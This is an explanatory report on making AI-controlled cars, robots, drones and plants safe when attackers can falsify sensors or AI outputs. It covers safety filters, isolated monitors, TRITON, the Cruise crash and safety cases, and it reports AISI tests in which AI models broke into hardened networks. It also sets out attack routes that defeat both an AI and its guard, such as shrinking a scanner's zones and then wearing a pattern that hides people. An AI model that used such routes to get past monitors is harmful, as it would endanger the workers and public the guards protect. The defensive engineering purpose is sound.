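| Distance to the obstacle | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration | Command that reaches the car |
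|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 31.4 m | 4.0 m/s² | 1 m/s², unchanged |
| 50 m | 21.4 m | 0.5 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 11.4 m | −3.0 m/s² | Brake at 3 m/s² |
| 28.6 m | 0 m | −7.0 m/s² | Brake at 7 m/s² |

A safety filter is software that applies the rule by choosing the permitted command closest to the AI's own. If the AI is already braking harder than the rule requires, the filter changes nothing. The example leaves out the delay before the brakes act, which at this speed would use up 10 m of the margin if it lasted 0.5 s. A larger α lets the AI drive freely for longer but makes the filter brake more sharply near the limit.

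Like the proof for emergency braking, this one applies only to the car's true state. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) points out that nobody knows this state exactly when an attacker may have altered the readings. If a false sensor adds 5 m to every distance, the filter will let the car approach as if the obstacle were 5 m further away. The car can then hit the obstacle at up to √(2 × 7 × 5) = 8.4 m/s, or 30 km/h, even though every command satisfied the condition.

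*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for drones that allows for false sensor readings. The designer decides how many sensors an attacker might control. The filter then works out every state the drone could be in if that many sensors were giving false readings, and passes only commands that are safe in all of them. If a car's two distance sensors report 50 m and 30 m and either could be false, such a filter has to assume 30 m. At 20 m/s it would brake at about 6.5 m/s². The attacker could no longer cause a crash by making an obstacle seem 20 m farther away, but could still make the car brake hard unnecessarily.

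Tan and colleagues report that the filter kept a real drone safe under attack, but that some attacks leave no command that is safe in every possible state. In those cases the drone receives a zero-velocity command. This is a cautious last resort for a drone, which can hover, but a car on a motorway has no equally good option.

### Keeping the limits out of the attacker's reach

An intruder who takes over the AI's computer may be able to switch off a filter that runs on the same computer. Nesti and colleagues addressed this by dividing the computer of a small rover, which drove through a corridor using lidar and a camera, into two isolated partitions. The neural network ran in a partition with internet access, while the monitor and motor control ran in the other, which had no internet access.

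The monitor limited the rover to 1.5 m/s near an obstacle and to 1 m/s when it came closer. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. Nesti and colleagues then simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The rover weaved along the corridor, but the monitor slowed it near the walls, and it finished the 20 m course without a collision or a safety stop. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100 ms lidar cycle.

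This is good evidence that a simple limit can contain an AI whose output an attacker has altered. But the limit was easy to define in the corridor, because every obstacle was something to avoid and stopping was always safe. The test also did not include an attack on the lidar, which the monitor and the network shared.

### Safety instrumented systems in plants

In process plants, the last automatic protection is usually a safety instrumented system. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* gives the example of one that keeps a storage tank from overflowing if the ordinary control system fails. If an AI replaces the control system, the separate safety system can stay unchanged.

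The chance that such a shutdown won't work when the plant needs it is its average probability of failure on demand, PFDavg. Engineers estimate it from the time T between tests and the rate λ of dangerous failures that the equipment can't detect by itself. A failure stays hidden for T/2 on average, so the formula is the same as for a stop circuit:

PFDavg ≈ λT/2

With λ = 10⁻⁶ failures per hour and one test a year (8,760 hours), the result is about 0.0044, or one failure in 228 demands. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). According to The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), SIL 2 covers failure probabilities from 0.001 up to 0.01 for functions that a plant rarely needs, so this shutdown falls in that range.

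An AI controller can make an accident more likely without changing the probability that the shutdown fails when needed. If the plant needs the shutdown once every ten years, the shutdown fails to act when needed about once every 2,280 years. If the AI runs the process closer to its limit and the plant needs the shutdown once every two years, that failure happens about once every 460 years.

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that a misbehaving AI is mainly a reliability problem when the plant has an independent safety function, because the AI will trigger too many shutdowns. To prevent this, they suggest keeping the old controller and adding a monitor that returns control to it before the safety function has to stop the plant. The example above suggests that the monitor matters for safety too. In a plant with no independent shutdown, the monitor and the old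 controller must provide all the protection. Winther and Fredriksen consider this workable if the process changes slowly enough for the switch to happen in time.

The calculated risk reduction also depends on the quality of the tests. The 61508 Association works through a system with three pressure sensors, duplicated logic and two shutdown valves, which at first appears to reduce risk by a factor of 777. With a stricter allowance for shared failures and for faults that the tests miss, the factor falls to 295. For instance, closing a valve in a test shows that it moves, but not whether it leaks. In the final calculation, the valves account for about 80% of the failure probability and the logic for less than 0.1%, so better logic would hardly reduce it.

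PFDavg covers only random hardware failures. It leaves out a pressure limit that an engineer set too high, a program that an intruder changed, and a bypass that nobody removed. If a maintenance crew left the shutdown in the example bypassed for one day a year, the plant would be unprotected for an additional 1/365 (0.0027) of the time. This would increase the calculated 0.0044 by more than half.

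### An AI controller with hard limits

In August 2018, Google and its AI company DeepMind described an early example of an AI that controlled industrial equipment within fixed limits. The system adjusted the cooling of several Google data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible settings would affect energy use. The system discarded settings with low-confidence predictions, then chose the most efficient of the remaining settings that met the operators' safety limits.

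The AI ran in the cloud, and the local control system checked its choice against the limits again before changing anything. If communication failed or the AI broke a limit, the local system took over with conventional rules. Operators could also switch the AI off at any time. Google reported average energy savings of around 30%, and said it had deliberately kept the AI within a narrower range than it might have used, giving up some energy savings.

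This is close to a Simplex design, with the conventional rules as the safe controller. The risk was also fairly low, since a data centre warms up over minutes and a mistake is more likely to damage servers than people. The savings figures come from the company itself. More recently, a learned controller ran a distillation column in Japan for 35 days in 2022. The column's owner, by then named ENEOS Materials, put the controller into regular use in 2023.

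### When one cause defeats several protections

Two detectors that share a camera can fail together under attack, just as the same false reading can mislead both an AI and its operator. Suppose each detector misses one person in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in a million cases. But if an attacker manipulates what the shared camera records, both miss the person almost every time.

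Let q be the share of cases in which such an attack succeeds. The probability that both detectors miss is then

q + (1 − q)/1,000,000

If one case in 10,000 involves a successful attack, the failure rate is about 101 in a million, and attacks cause nearly all of these failures. Replacing both detectors with perfect ones that use the same camera would reduce the rate only to 100 in a million.

Engineers already allow for shared hardware failures, usually by assuming that a fraction β of all failures disables every channel at once. Lundteigen and Rausand apply this method to three sensors in a two-out-of-three arrangement. Any two sensors can trigger the shutdown, so one broken sensor cannot block or cause it. The table uses their failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and yearly tests, with β = 10%.

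| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.0044 |
| Two out of three, all failures independent | 0.00008 |
| Two out of three, 10% of failures shared | 0.0005 |

The two extra sensors would reduce the probability by a factor of 57 if all failures were independent, but by a factor of only 9 with shared failures. Shared failures account for nearly nine-tenths of the remaining probability.

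This calculation doesn't suit attacks well. Engineers estimate β from experience with causes such as corrosion and faulty maintenance, which occur at some average rate. An attacker chooses when to strike, and may strike every machine of the same type on the same day. Asking which single input, if falsified, could defeat all the protections is therefore more useful. In the rover, this is the lidar. The isolated partition protects the monitor from an intruder on the internet, but a laser that removes an obstacle from the lidar's data would hide it from both the network and the monitor. A bumper switch or an ultrasonic sensor would still detect the obstacle, although perhaps too late to avoid touching it.

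### TRITON and the independence of the safety system

In 2017, intruders worked their way through the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malware on the controllers of its safety instrumented system. The malware, known as TRITON, could change the controllers' programs. The attack, which became public that December, did not involve AI.

The intruders were discovered because some of the controllers shut the plant down in August. These controllers ran their program on redundant processors that compared results, and a check between the processors had failed. FireEye, the security company that investigated, thought the intruders had triggered the shutdown by accident while preparing to cause physical damage.

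The safety system had its own sensors and logic, so a calculation of hardware failures would have counted it as independent of the control system. But the intruders could reach it over the network from a computer that engineers used to program it, and a physical key switch on the controllers was set to allow changes. Redundant processors protect against the failure of one processor, but much less against someone who loads the same new program onto all of them. In this case they helped only because the intruders made a mistake.

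The attack also undermines how engineers combine probabilities. The estimate of one failure in 2,280 years holds only if the shutdown is no more likely to fail when the plant needs it than at other times. An intruder who controls both the process and the safety system can disable the shutdown and then cause the dangerous pressure, so the 0.0044 figure can't be used to predict the outcome.

An AI with permission to change the safety system's program would create a similar path, even if its owner installed it only to help engineers write code. Winther and Fredriksen ask designers who rely on a backup controller to show that neither the AI nor the monitor can make it fail. De Niz (2022), in *Assurance and Security for AI CPS*, likewise wants the component that blocks unsafe actions to be protected against attacks as well as faults.

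### The Cruise crash and the choice of a safe stop

On the road, the last automatic protection is usually a minimal risk condition. A car can reach it by braking in its lane, pulling over or driving to a safer place. Braking in the lane is simplest for the software to carry out, but leaves the car as an obstacle in traffic. A driver who approaches a stopped car at 30 m/s, takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 109 m to stop. Pulling over removes this danger, but requires the car to keep perceiving its surroundings and driving correctly just after something has gone wrong.

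On 2 October 2023, this choice injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. A human-driven car hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise's lawyers hired, found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and had lost track of the pedestrian. After a minor side impact, moving out of traffic is often sensible. The manoeuvre worked as the developers intended, but it relied on the same perception that had just failed. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would remain stopped after a similar crash.

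A rule that a car must never move after a crash would cause other injuries, for example if the car stops on a railway crossing. The developers of Auto GCAS dealt with a similar conflict by ranking their requirements. The system must first do no harm, then not interfere with the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that the system does not act if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because wrong navigation data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The same ranking would have ruled out the Cruise car pulling over until its software could account for what the car had hit.

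A car also has to reach its minimal risk condition with whatever sensors still work. De Niz describes a vehicle that uses lidar with a 20 m range and falls back on sonar with a 5 m range. It can brake at 10 m/s², so it can drive at up to 20 m/s with lidar but only 10 m/s with sonar. If the lidar fails at full speed, slowing to 10 m/s takes one second and 15 m, and stopping from there takes another 5 m.

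These distances add up to exactly the 20 m that the lidar had shown to be clear before it failed. A delay of 0.1 s before braking would add 2 m that no sensor had checked. The design also doesn't protect a person who steps into those 20 m after the failure, since the sonar can't detect anyone until they are 5 m away. The vehicle switches to sonar only if it detects that its lidar has failed, and a lidar under attack may keep delivering data that look normal.

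### The cost of false stops

Every automatic protection sometimes triggers when it isn't needed. Suppose a monitor checks a car's surroundings ten times a second and wrongly triggers a stop in one check per million. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so the car stops needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 3,000 cars on the road, this happens about 108 times an hour. Requiring three alarms in a row before stopping would prevent most of these stops, but would add 0.2 s of delay, or 4 m of travel at 20 m/s, to every justified stop.

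Some false stops cause rear-end collisions, and an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant rapidly changes the temperature and pressure of the process. People also lose patience with protections that interrupt their work. During the development of Auto GCAS, a pilot said a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

The developers therefore asked test pilots to dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began less than 1.5 s before the last possible moment. Starting this late won the pilots' trust, but it leaves little room for error in the measured height. Hobbs and colleagues point out that lift doors can be set the opposite way, to reopen even when they may not need to, because an unnecessary reopening delays passengers by a few seconds and they can usually take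 the stairs.

Nesti and colleagues made the rover's safety zones narrower at the sides than in front, because wider side zones would have caused many false stops in a corridor only about two metres wide. This was reasonable when the network could command at most 1 m/s, but the attack had raised that limit to 2 m/s.

An adversary who can't defeat a protection may still be able to trigger it. A false object in the lidar data can make a car brake, and the San Francisco protesters stopped driverless cars with traffic cones. In a plant, an intruder who falsifies two of three pressure sensors can shut down production without putting anyone in immediate danger. Such attacks become easier when engineers set more cautious limits.

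Designers can reduce the damage by making the response proportionate. The rover slowed down before it stopped, and a barrier function corrects the AI's command only as far as necessary. Designers also have to decide who may end a stop. If a person must release every stopped car, an attacker who stops many at once can overload the remote staff, as the San Francisco blackout did. But a car that always resumes by itself may move off with someone underneath. One compromise is to let a car resume by itself after braking for an object that has gone, but to require a person's approval after any contact.

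## Making a safety case when an adversary can choose the errors

Engineers who have fitted a machine with monitors, limits and emergency stops still have to convince others, through a safety case, that it is safe enough to use. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. Regulators set goals and left operators to show how they met them, because detailed rules risked lagging behind the technology.

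*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the arm stops within half a second". Evidence is information that establishes facts, such as a record of measured stopping times. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. It often rests on an unwritten assumption, for instance that a worn brake works as well as the new one used in the test.

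### A case for one robot cell

Suppose a factory wants to use a camera and a neural network to slow a robot arm from 1 m/s to 0.1 m/s when a person approaches. In the earlier example with the same speeds, the person and the arm together covered 1.16 m before the arm stopped. If the detector needs up to 0.4 s to report a person, they cover another 0.4 s × (1.6 + 1) m/s = 1.04 m. With 0.3 m for measurement errors, the detector has to respond to anyone who comes within 2.5 m.

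The top claim is that the cell is acceptably safe for trained staff in this hall. In their hazard analysis, the engineers found that the arm can injure people only by hitting them at more than 0.1 m/s, so they support the top claim with three others.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| At 0.1 m/s, the arm injures nobody | Measured force and pressure of collisions | The tests covered every tool and every part of the body the arm can reach |
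| The detector misses at most one approach in 10,000 | 30,000 test approaches without a miss | People in the hall look and move like those in the tests |
| After a report, the arm slows before it reaches the person | Measured stopping times | No load or speed in daily use is worse than those tested |

Now someone walks towards the arm in a shirt with a printed pattern that hides people from the network. The detector reports nobody, and the arm keeps moving at 1 m/s. All the evidence in the table is still correct. The detector did find everyone in 30,000 approaches, and the arm would have slowed if it had received a signal. But the attack makes the assumption that people in the hall look like those in the tests false, and without that assumption the evidence no longer supports the claim about the detector.

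*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets the standard that no credible new information should be able to change the verdict on a safety case. By that standard, this case was inadequate before anyone printed the shirt, because researchers had already published attacks of this kind.

### Repairing the case with a scanner

The engineers can add a safety-rated laser scanner, which its maker has certified for use in safety functions. It sweeps the floor around the arm and triggers a stop when anything enters its zone. It doesn't classify what it detects, so a pattern that hides people from the neural network doesn't affect it.

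The zone must be large enough even if the AI does nothing to slow the arm. If the scanner responds in 0.1 s, a person and an arm at full speed together cover 1.42 m before the arm stops. A scanner at leg height may also miss an outstretched arm, so the engineers add 0.9 m for reach, for a total of 2.3 m. If they assumed that the AI had already slowed the arm to 0.1 m/s, they would calculate a zone of about 1.3 m, which would be adequate in normal operation but a metre too short during the attack.

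Engineers making the safety case cannot multiply the failure rates of the scanner and the detector. If the scanner fails to stop the arm once in 100,000 approaches, the case has to use that rate alone for an attack that has already defeated the detector.

The repaired case replaces a claim about how well a neural network recognises people with several claims that engineers know how to check:

- The scanner covers every route to the arm, including over a low fence and from behind a stack of pallets.
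- Its stop signal reaches the motors without passing through the computer that runs the AI.
- Nobody can change its zones over the network, and staff notice if a maintenance crew leaves it bypassed.
- No single action defeats both the scanner and the camera (a common-cause failure).

The last of these needs the most new work. The scanner's certificate covers random faults and the quality of its design, but not sabotage with a mirror or an infrared laser. Studies of lidar on cars give reason to test for both kinds of attack.

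The repair also means the factory loses part of the time it hoped to save with a neural network, because the scanner stops the arm for any trolley that comes within 2.3 m.

### What tests without a failure can show

The table's figure of one miss in 10,000 comes from a standard statistical calculation. If the detector misses each approach with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n approaches without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so if p were larger than 3/n, a test of n approaches would finish without a miss less than one time in 20. Engineers call 3/n the 95% upper bound on p, and for 30,000 approaches it is one in 10,000.

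This is weaker than it sounds. If people approach the arm 200 times a day, the result is compatible with one miss every 50 days. It also holds only for approaches like those in the test. Suppose that an attacker interferes with a share a of all approaches and succeeds in a share s of those. The overall probability of a miss is then

(1 − a)·p + a·s

With p at one in 10,000, a at one in 1,000 and s at one half, the detector misses about six approaches in 10,000, and the attacker causes five of those six. Ten times as many ordinary tests could reduce p to one in 100,000 but would not change a·s.

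Even without an attacker, testing alone can't support the claims engineers make about aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about a billion hours of tests, or some 115,000 years. Aircraft engineers avoid this by starting from a detailed understanding of the design. If that understanding makes them 95% confident that a system contains no dangerous faults, n hours without a failure justify expecting about 10n more. They can test for 10,000 hours, operate a few aircraft for the next 100,000, and use that experience to justify the years of operation that follow.

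Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that systems with learned components qualify for this method, because nobody understands them well enough to have the initial confidence it requires. An adversary also undermines the method's second half, the reliance on past safe operation, because a year of safe operation is good evidence about the next year only if nobody develops an attack in between.

### A fleet that meets one reusable attack

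The same arithmetic applies to a fleet of automated cars that drives a billion kilometres a year. Suppose its owner sets a target of 10⁻⁸ harmful events per kilometre, which is ten a year. (If "harmful" meant "fatal", this would be a poor target. Bloomfield and Rushby put the rate of fatal accidents in the United States at a little over ten per billion miles, or about six per billion kilometres.)

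To show with 95% confidence that they meet the target, the cars must drive 3/10⁻⁸ = 300 million kilometres without a harmful event. A hundred test cars that each drive 100,000 km a year would need 30 years. The whole fleet would need less than four months, but it would already be in public use, so the public would be exposed to the risk during the test. A fleet that exactly meets the target has only a 5% chance of passing, and one twice as safe has a 22% chance.

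Suppose somebody designs a false road sign that confuses the cars, and other people copy it. The cars encounter it 50,000 times a year, or once every 20,000 km, and one encounter in 1,000 leads to harm.

| Source of harm | Calculation | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 10⁹ km × 10⁻⁸ per km | 10 |
| The attack | 50,000 encounters × 1/1,000 | 50 |
| Total | | 60 |

The fleet now causes six times as much harm as its target allows, although the cars and their software have not changed. The 300 million kilometres of driving provide no evidence about the 50 additional events, because none of the cars encountered the sign during that driving.

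The owner could test the attack directly. To limit harm to five events a year, no more than one encounter in 10,000 can lead to harm. Showing this would take 30,000 encounters without harm on a test track or in a realistic simulator, which is feasible. But the result would apply only to the sign tested, and the attacker can print a different one.

Engineers have three main ways to address adversarial errors in a safety case. They can estimate how much effort an attack takes, assume that it succeeds and limit the harm, or try to show that the AI resists it.

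### Rating the attacker's effort

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, engineers rate how feasible each attack is. In one of the standard's example schemes, an attack gets more points if it takes more time, requires more expertise, inside knowledge or specialized equipment, or depends on access that is harder to get. An attack with 13 points or fewer is rated highly feasible, and one with 25 or more is rated as having very low feasibility. Engineers combine this rating with the severity of the harm to decide which attacks need more protection.

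The method is useful because it relies on information engineers have. Nobody knows how many people will try to attack a car next year, but an assessor can judge whether an attack requires a specialist with a laser array or could be done in an afternoon with a printer. A team with 200 possible attacks on its list needs a way like this to decide where to start.

The rating is hard to use in a safety case because its points are not probabilities, so a "low" rating can't be converted into a number of events per kilometre and added to the fleet's total. The rating can also measure the wrong effort. If a specialist spends six months on a false sign and posts the design online, the first attack takes six months, but each of the next 49,999 takes a few minutes. An assessor therefore has to rate the effort needed to make the easiest copy.

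Ratings also go out of date, and results from 2026 suggest that this now happens quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, based on how long a human expert would need. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over two years, the length would grow 8-fold at the first rate and 34-fold at the second, so an assessor's two-year forecast based on the November rate would have looked far too low by February. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends.

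Some of AISI's tests are relevant to industrial plants. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes AISI's "Cooling Tower" exercise as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed, doing so in three of ten attempts. The network was small and undefended, and the model started with access to it.

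On 1 December 2026, AISI reported on a harder exercise, a simulated company network with strong protections and no planted weakness. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure.

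The effect on a rating can be drastic. Suppose an assessor once judged that an expert would need up to six months to break into the network technicians use to set a robot's scanner, and a colleague repeats the assessment for an attacker with an AI agent of this kind. The points follow the standard's example scheme, but the judgments are invented.

| Factor | First assessment | Points | With an AI agent | Points |
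|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months | 17 | Up to a day | 0 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | Restricted | 3 | Restricted | 3 |
| Opportunity | Easy | 1 | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 | Standard | 0 |
| Total | Very low feasibility | 27 | High feasibility | 7 |

The December result is a poor guide to what would happen in factories. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No human defenders watched the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The exercise used office-type Windows systems and did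 not test whether AI makes it easier to design an adversarial sticker or spoof a lidar.

The switched-off safeguards may be the least durable of these reassurances. Anyone can download an open-weight model and modify it, including its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A car stays on the road for well over a decade, so a rating from its design phase needs a review date, probably within months.

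### Assuming that the attack succeeds

Engineers can avoid predicting the attacker's skill by assuming the worst output the AI could produce and showing that something else limits the harm. The repaired robot case does this, because the arm stops however easy it is to hide from the neural network. Progress in AI therefore doesn't weaken the argument about the detector, though the engineers still have to keep attackers away from the scanner.

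This is the strongest reply where a limit exists, but on the road there may be no limit that is both simple and sufficient. With perfect sensors, Volvo's standard emergency braking avoided 17 in 20 simulated Tempe crashes. If a separate emergency brake prevented the same share of the attack's 50 harmful events a year, the remaining 7.5 would still take up three-quarters of the fleet's target. An attacker may also degrade the sensors.

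A company can also limit how long an attack lasts. The fleet meets the false sign about 137 times a day, so harm occurs about once a week on average. If the company recognised the attack at the first harmful event and halted or corrected its cars within a day, it could expect about 1.1 harmful events in all. It may not recognise the attack that early, because investigators may see only a car that braked for no apparent reason.

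### Presenting robustness tests and proofs

The remaining option is to show that the AI itself resists attack, and sometimes this is unavoidable. A driverless car, for example, needs learned perception to recognize that a school bus has its stop sign out, so the car's safety case has to include some claim about that perception.

A proof of robustness covers every attack within a stated set, including those nobody has thought of, but it does not cover attacks outside that set. A certificate for faint changes to an image, for example, does not cover a visible patch. A robust network can also be wrong, since one that always answers "nobody there" gives the same answer under every attack. Bloomfield and Rushby make a related objection when they write that engineers need accurate perception rather than robustness.

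Tests against known attacks cover larger changes, but their results go out of date, as effort ratings do. After Wang and colleagues found that older sticker attacks rarely worked on production cars, a manufacturer could have claimed in a safety case that its cars resist printed attacks. The false signs that Ma and colleagues later designed show that the earlier result, though correct, would not have supported such a general claim.

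Robustness can also depend on conditions in ways that an overall score doesn't show. Habli and colleagues describe a comparison of small image classifiers in which the model that performed best depended on how much haze the researchers added to the pictures. The most accurate model in clear air would have been the wrong choice for fog.

For the robot cell, it makes sense to rest the safety claim on the scanner and use robustness tests to show that the scanner won't have to stop the arm every hour. Effort ratings can help the team decide which of the remaining routes to close first. The safety case for a driverless car is weaker because it has to rely much more on robustness evidence.

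### Trusting the AI or guarding it

This choice is part of a wider dispute about how to assure systems that contain AI. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two positions. In the "trustworthiness" perspective, engineers develop, test and analyse the AI until they can justify relying on it. In the "dependability" perspective, they rely only on components they understand almost completely, so they trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the second, though they describe a spectrum between the two and welcome work on both.

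Their main argument is that engineers can't explain why a neural network behaves safely, as a conventional safety case requires, but don't need to if guards can check the AI's actions without using AI themselves. For example, a conventional navigation system can keep a drone inside a permitted volume of air whatever the AI commands, and many robots can work inside similar "virtual cages".

A guard also needs information about the machine's surroundings, a difficulty that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss at length. If it checks the AI's plan against the AI's own picture of the road, it won't protect a pedestrian missing from that picture. If it uses simple sensors instead, it reacts late and crudely. They cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against side-on collisions at intersections.

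Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive, even without an attacker, to expect a second AI with different training to solve this problem. The two systems would have to fail independently, and they argue that some scenes are hard for every system and that no feasible test can establish independence.

They still see a use for the second AI, as a middle layer that keeps the simple guard from acting too often. Suppose a car's main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The simple guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard at the last moment. A second AI that also detected an obstruction could have changed lanes earlier. Nuclear plants have similar layers, with a control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system on which the safety claim depends.

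Habli and colleagues use an example from medicine to show the value of work on the AI itself. A model that learned to treat sepsis recommended a dangerously large change in the dose of a blood pressure drug in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made such changes in 3%. Developers adjusted the training to penalize large changes, and the model's share fell to 8%. Someone from the dependability side could reply that a few lines of ordinary code would have blocked every large change, but that code would also have blocked the ones clinicians made, presumably for good reasons.

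Much therefore depends on whether a simple component can recognise the hazard. Such a component can detect an object within 2.3 m of an arm, or a vessel above 9 bar, but not that a child is about to step out from behind a parked car. Where a simple guard is possible, Bloomfield and Rushby have the better argument. The possibility of attack strengthens it, because a guard removes the need to foresee what the AI will get wrong. Where no such guard exists, their position implies that nobody can yet make a strong safety case. Companies that already operate such machines will find that hard to accept, but that doesn't make the reasoning wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest changing the task where possible, for instance by giving an automated shuttle bus its own track.

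### Fitting the arguments together

Habli and colleagues at the University of York developed the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument to connect the parts of a safety case for AI. One part covers ethics, another covers the safety of the whole system, and others cover the models inside it, with single-purpose and general-purpose models treated separately. Each technical claim has to trace back to a hazard in the real setting.

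In the robot cell, the system argument contains the scanner, the stopping distances and the wiring. The model argument contains the detector's training data and its 30,000 tests. The ethical argument covers who carries the risk and who benefits, which the engineers' table left out. The factory's owner benefits from a faster cycle, while the workers next to the arm carry the risk. If the detector is worse at finding people in wheelchairs because few appear in the training data, workers who use wheelchairs carry more of that risk, and an average over all 30,000 tests won't show it.

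Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics point to a lack of robust evidence that safety cases make industries safer, and that a case can become a paper exercise. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006 highlighted this danger. Their scheme has no separate argument for security, and they call for closer integration of safety and security because safety work has historically focused on accidents.

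### Deriving the attacks from the design

Other researchers have worked on that integration for years, and the result is often called a security-informed safety case. Netkachova, Bloomfield and colleagues (2015), in *Using Structured Assurance Case Approach to Analyse Security and Reliability*, applied structured cases to critical infrastructure. Bandur, Lawford and colleagues (2023), in *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*, start from an existing safety case and identify what must be added or changed to address malicious intent. In the robot case, a reviewer doing this would come to the assumption about people in the hall and consider who could make it false.

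A manual review depends on the reviewers' imagination. Guerra, Castiglione and Lupu (2025), in *Automated Identification of Safety-Critical Attacks against CPS*, automate part of the work for cyber-physical systems. They combine three techniques:

1. STPA-Sec starts from the harm and identifies commands that would be unsafe in a given situation.
2. STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat, such as spoofing a message, tampering with data or blocking a service.
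3. Formal verification uses a program to search a model of the system for sequences of attack steps that end in a safety violation.

The output includes the route an attacker would take through the system. The method then generates fragments of a safety case, which show whether the system can operate at acceptable risk during an attack and whether its security controls are adequate. Guerra and colleagues illustrate the method with a railway traffic control system. *Identifying safety-critical attacks targeting cyber-physical systems* (2024), a thesis that Lupu supervised, applies related tools to railways, a power grid and avionics.

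Worked by hand for the robot cell, the unsafe command is "move at 1 m/s" while a person is within reach.

| Attack steps | Original cell | Cell with the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Wear a pattern that hides people from the network | Arm hits the person at full speed | Scanner stops the arm |
| Delay the detector's messages by flooding the network | Arm slows too late | Scanner stops the arm |
| Shrink the scanner's zones from a technician's laptop | Not applicable | No harm while the detector works |
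| Shrink the zones, then wear the pattern | Not applicable | Arm hits the person at full speed |

The last row shows the engineers what to protect next. If changing the zones requires a physical key at the scanner, an attacker on the network can no longer complete the sequence. In the corresponding fragment of the case, the engineers would claim that nobody can change the zones remotely and cite the wiring plan and a penetration test as evidence.

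A search of this kind finds only what the model of the system allows. If the engineers didn't include the possibility of a misleading shirt, the program won't find it. Nobody can describe a neural network's behaviour precisely enough to predict which shirts will mislead it, so it is sensible to model the detector as a component that may output anything. Using that model in the search again means assuming that the attack succeeds.

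### When human override counts as evidence

Engineers often count a person among the protections in a safety case, but whether this is justified depends on the hazard. In the robot cell, the arm can reach someone in about half a second, so the case can't rely on the emergency stop to prevent the collision. The stop can still support a claim about what happens after the collision, such as how quickly colleagues can stop an arm that is pressing someone against a table.

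The overflowing tank is a better candidate because the operator has 20 minutes. Process engineers commonly assume that a person responding to an alarm reduces risk by a factor of ten at most, which means succeeding nine times out of ten. The safety case still needs evidence for each step from noticing to acting. By the 3/n rule, 30 drills without a failure support a success rate of at least 90%, with 95% confidence. The drills must be unannounced and take place during normal work, because an operator who expects a drill will do better than on an ordinary night shift.

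Drills with an accurate display provide no evidence of how an operator would respond to an attack that falsifies it. Some drills should therefore use a false display and test whether the independent float switch alerts the operator. For remote staff who serve a whole fleet, the evidence must also cover hundreds of vehicles requesting help at the same time.

Habli and colleagues add that staff can't oversee an AI properly if they don't feel safe to disagree with it. A plant manager who reprimands an operator for an unnecessary shutdown has weakened the safety case, even though its documents are unchanged.

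### Events that reopen the case

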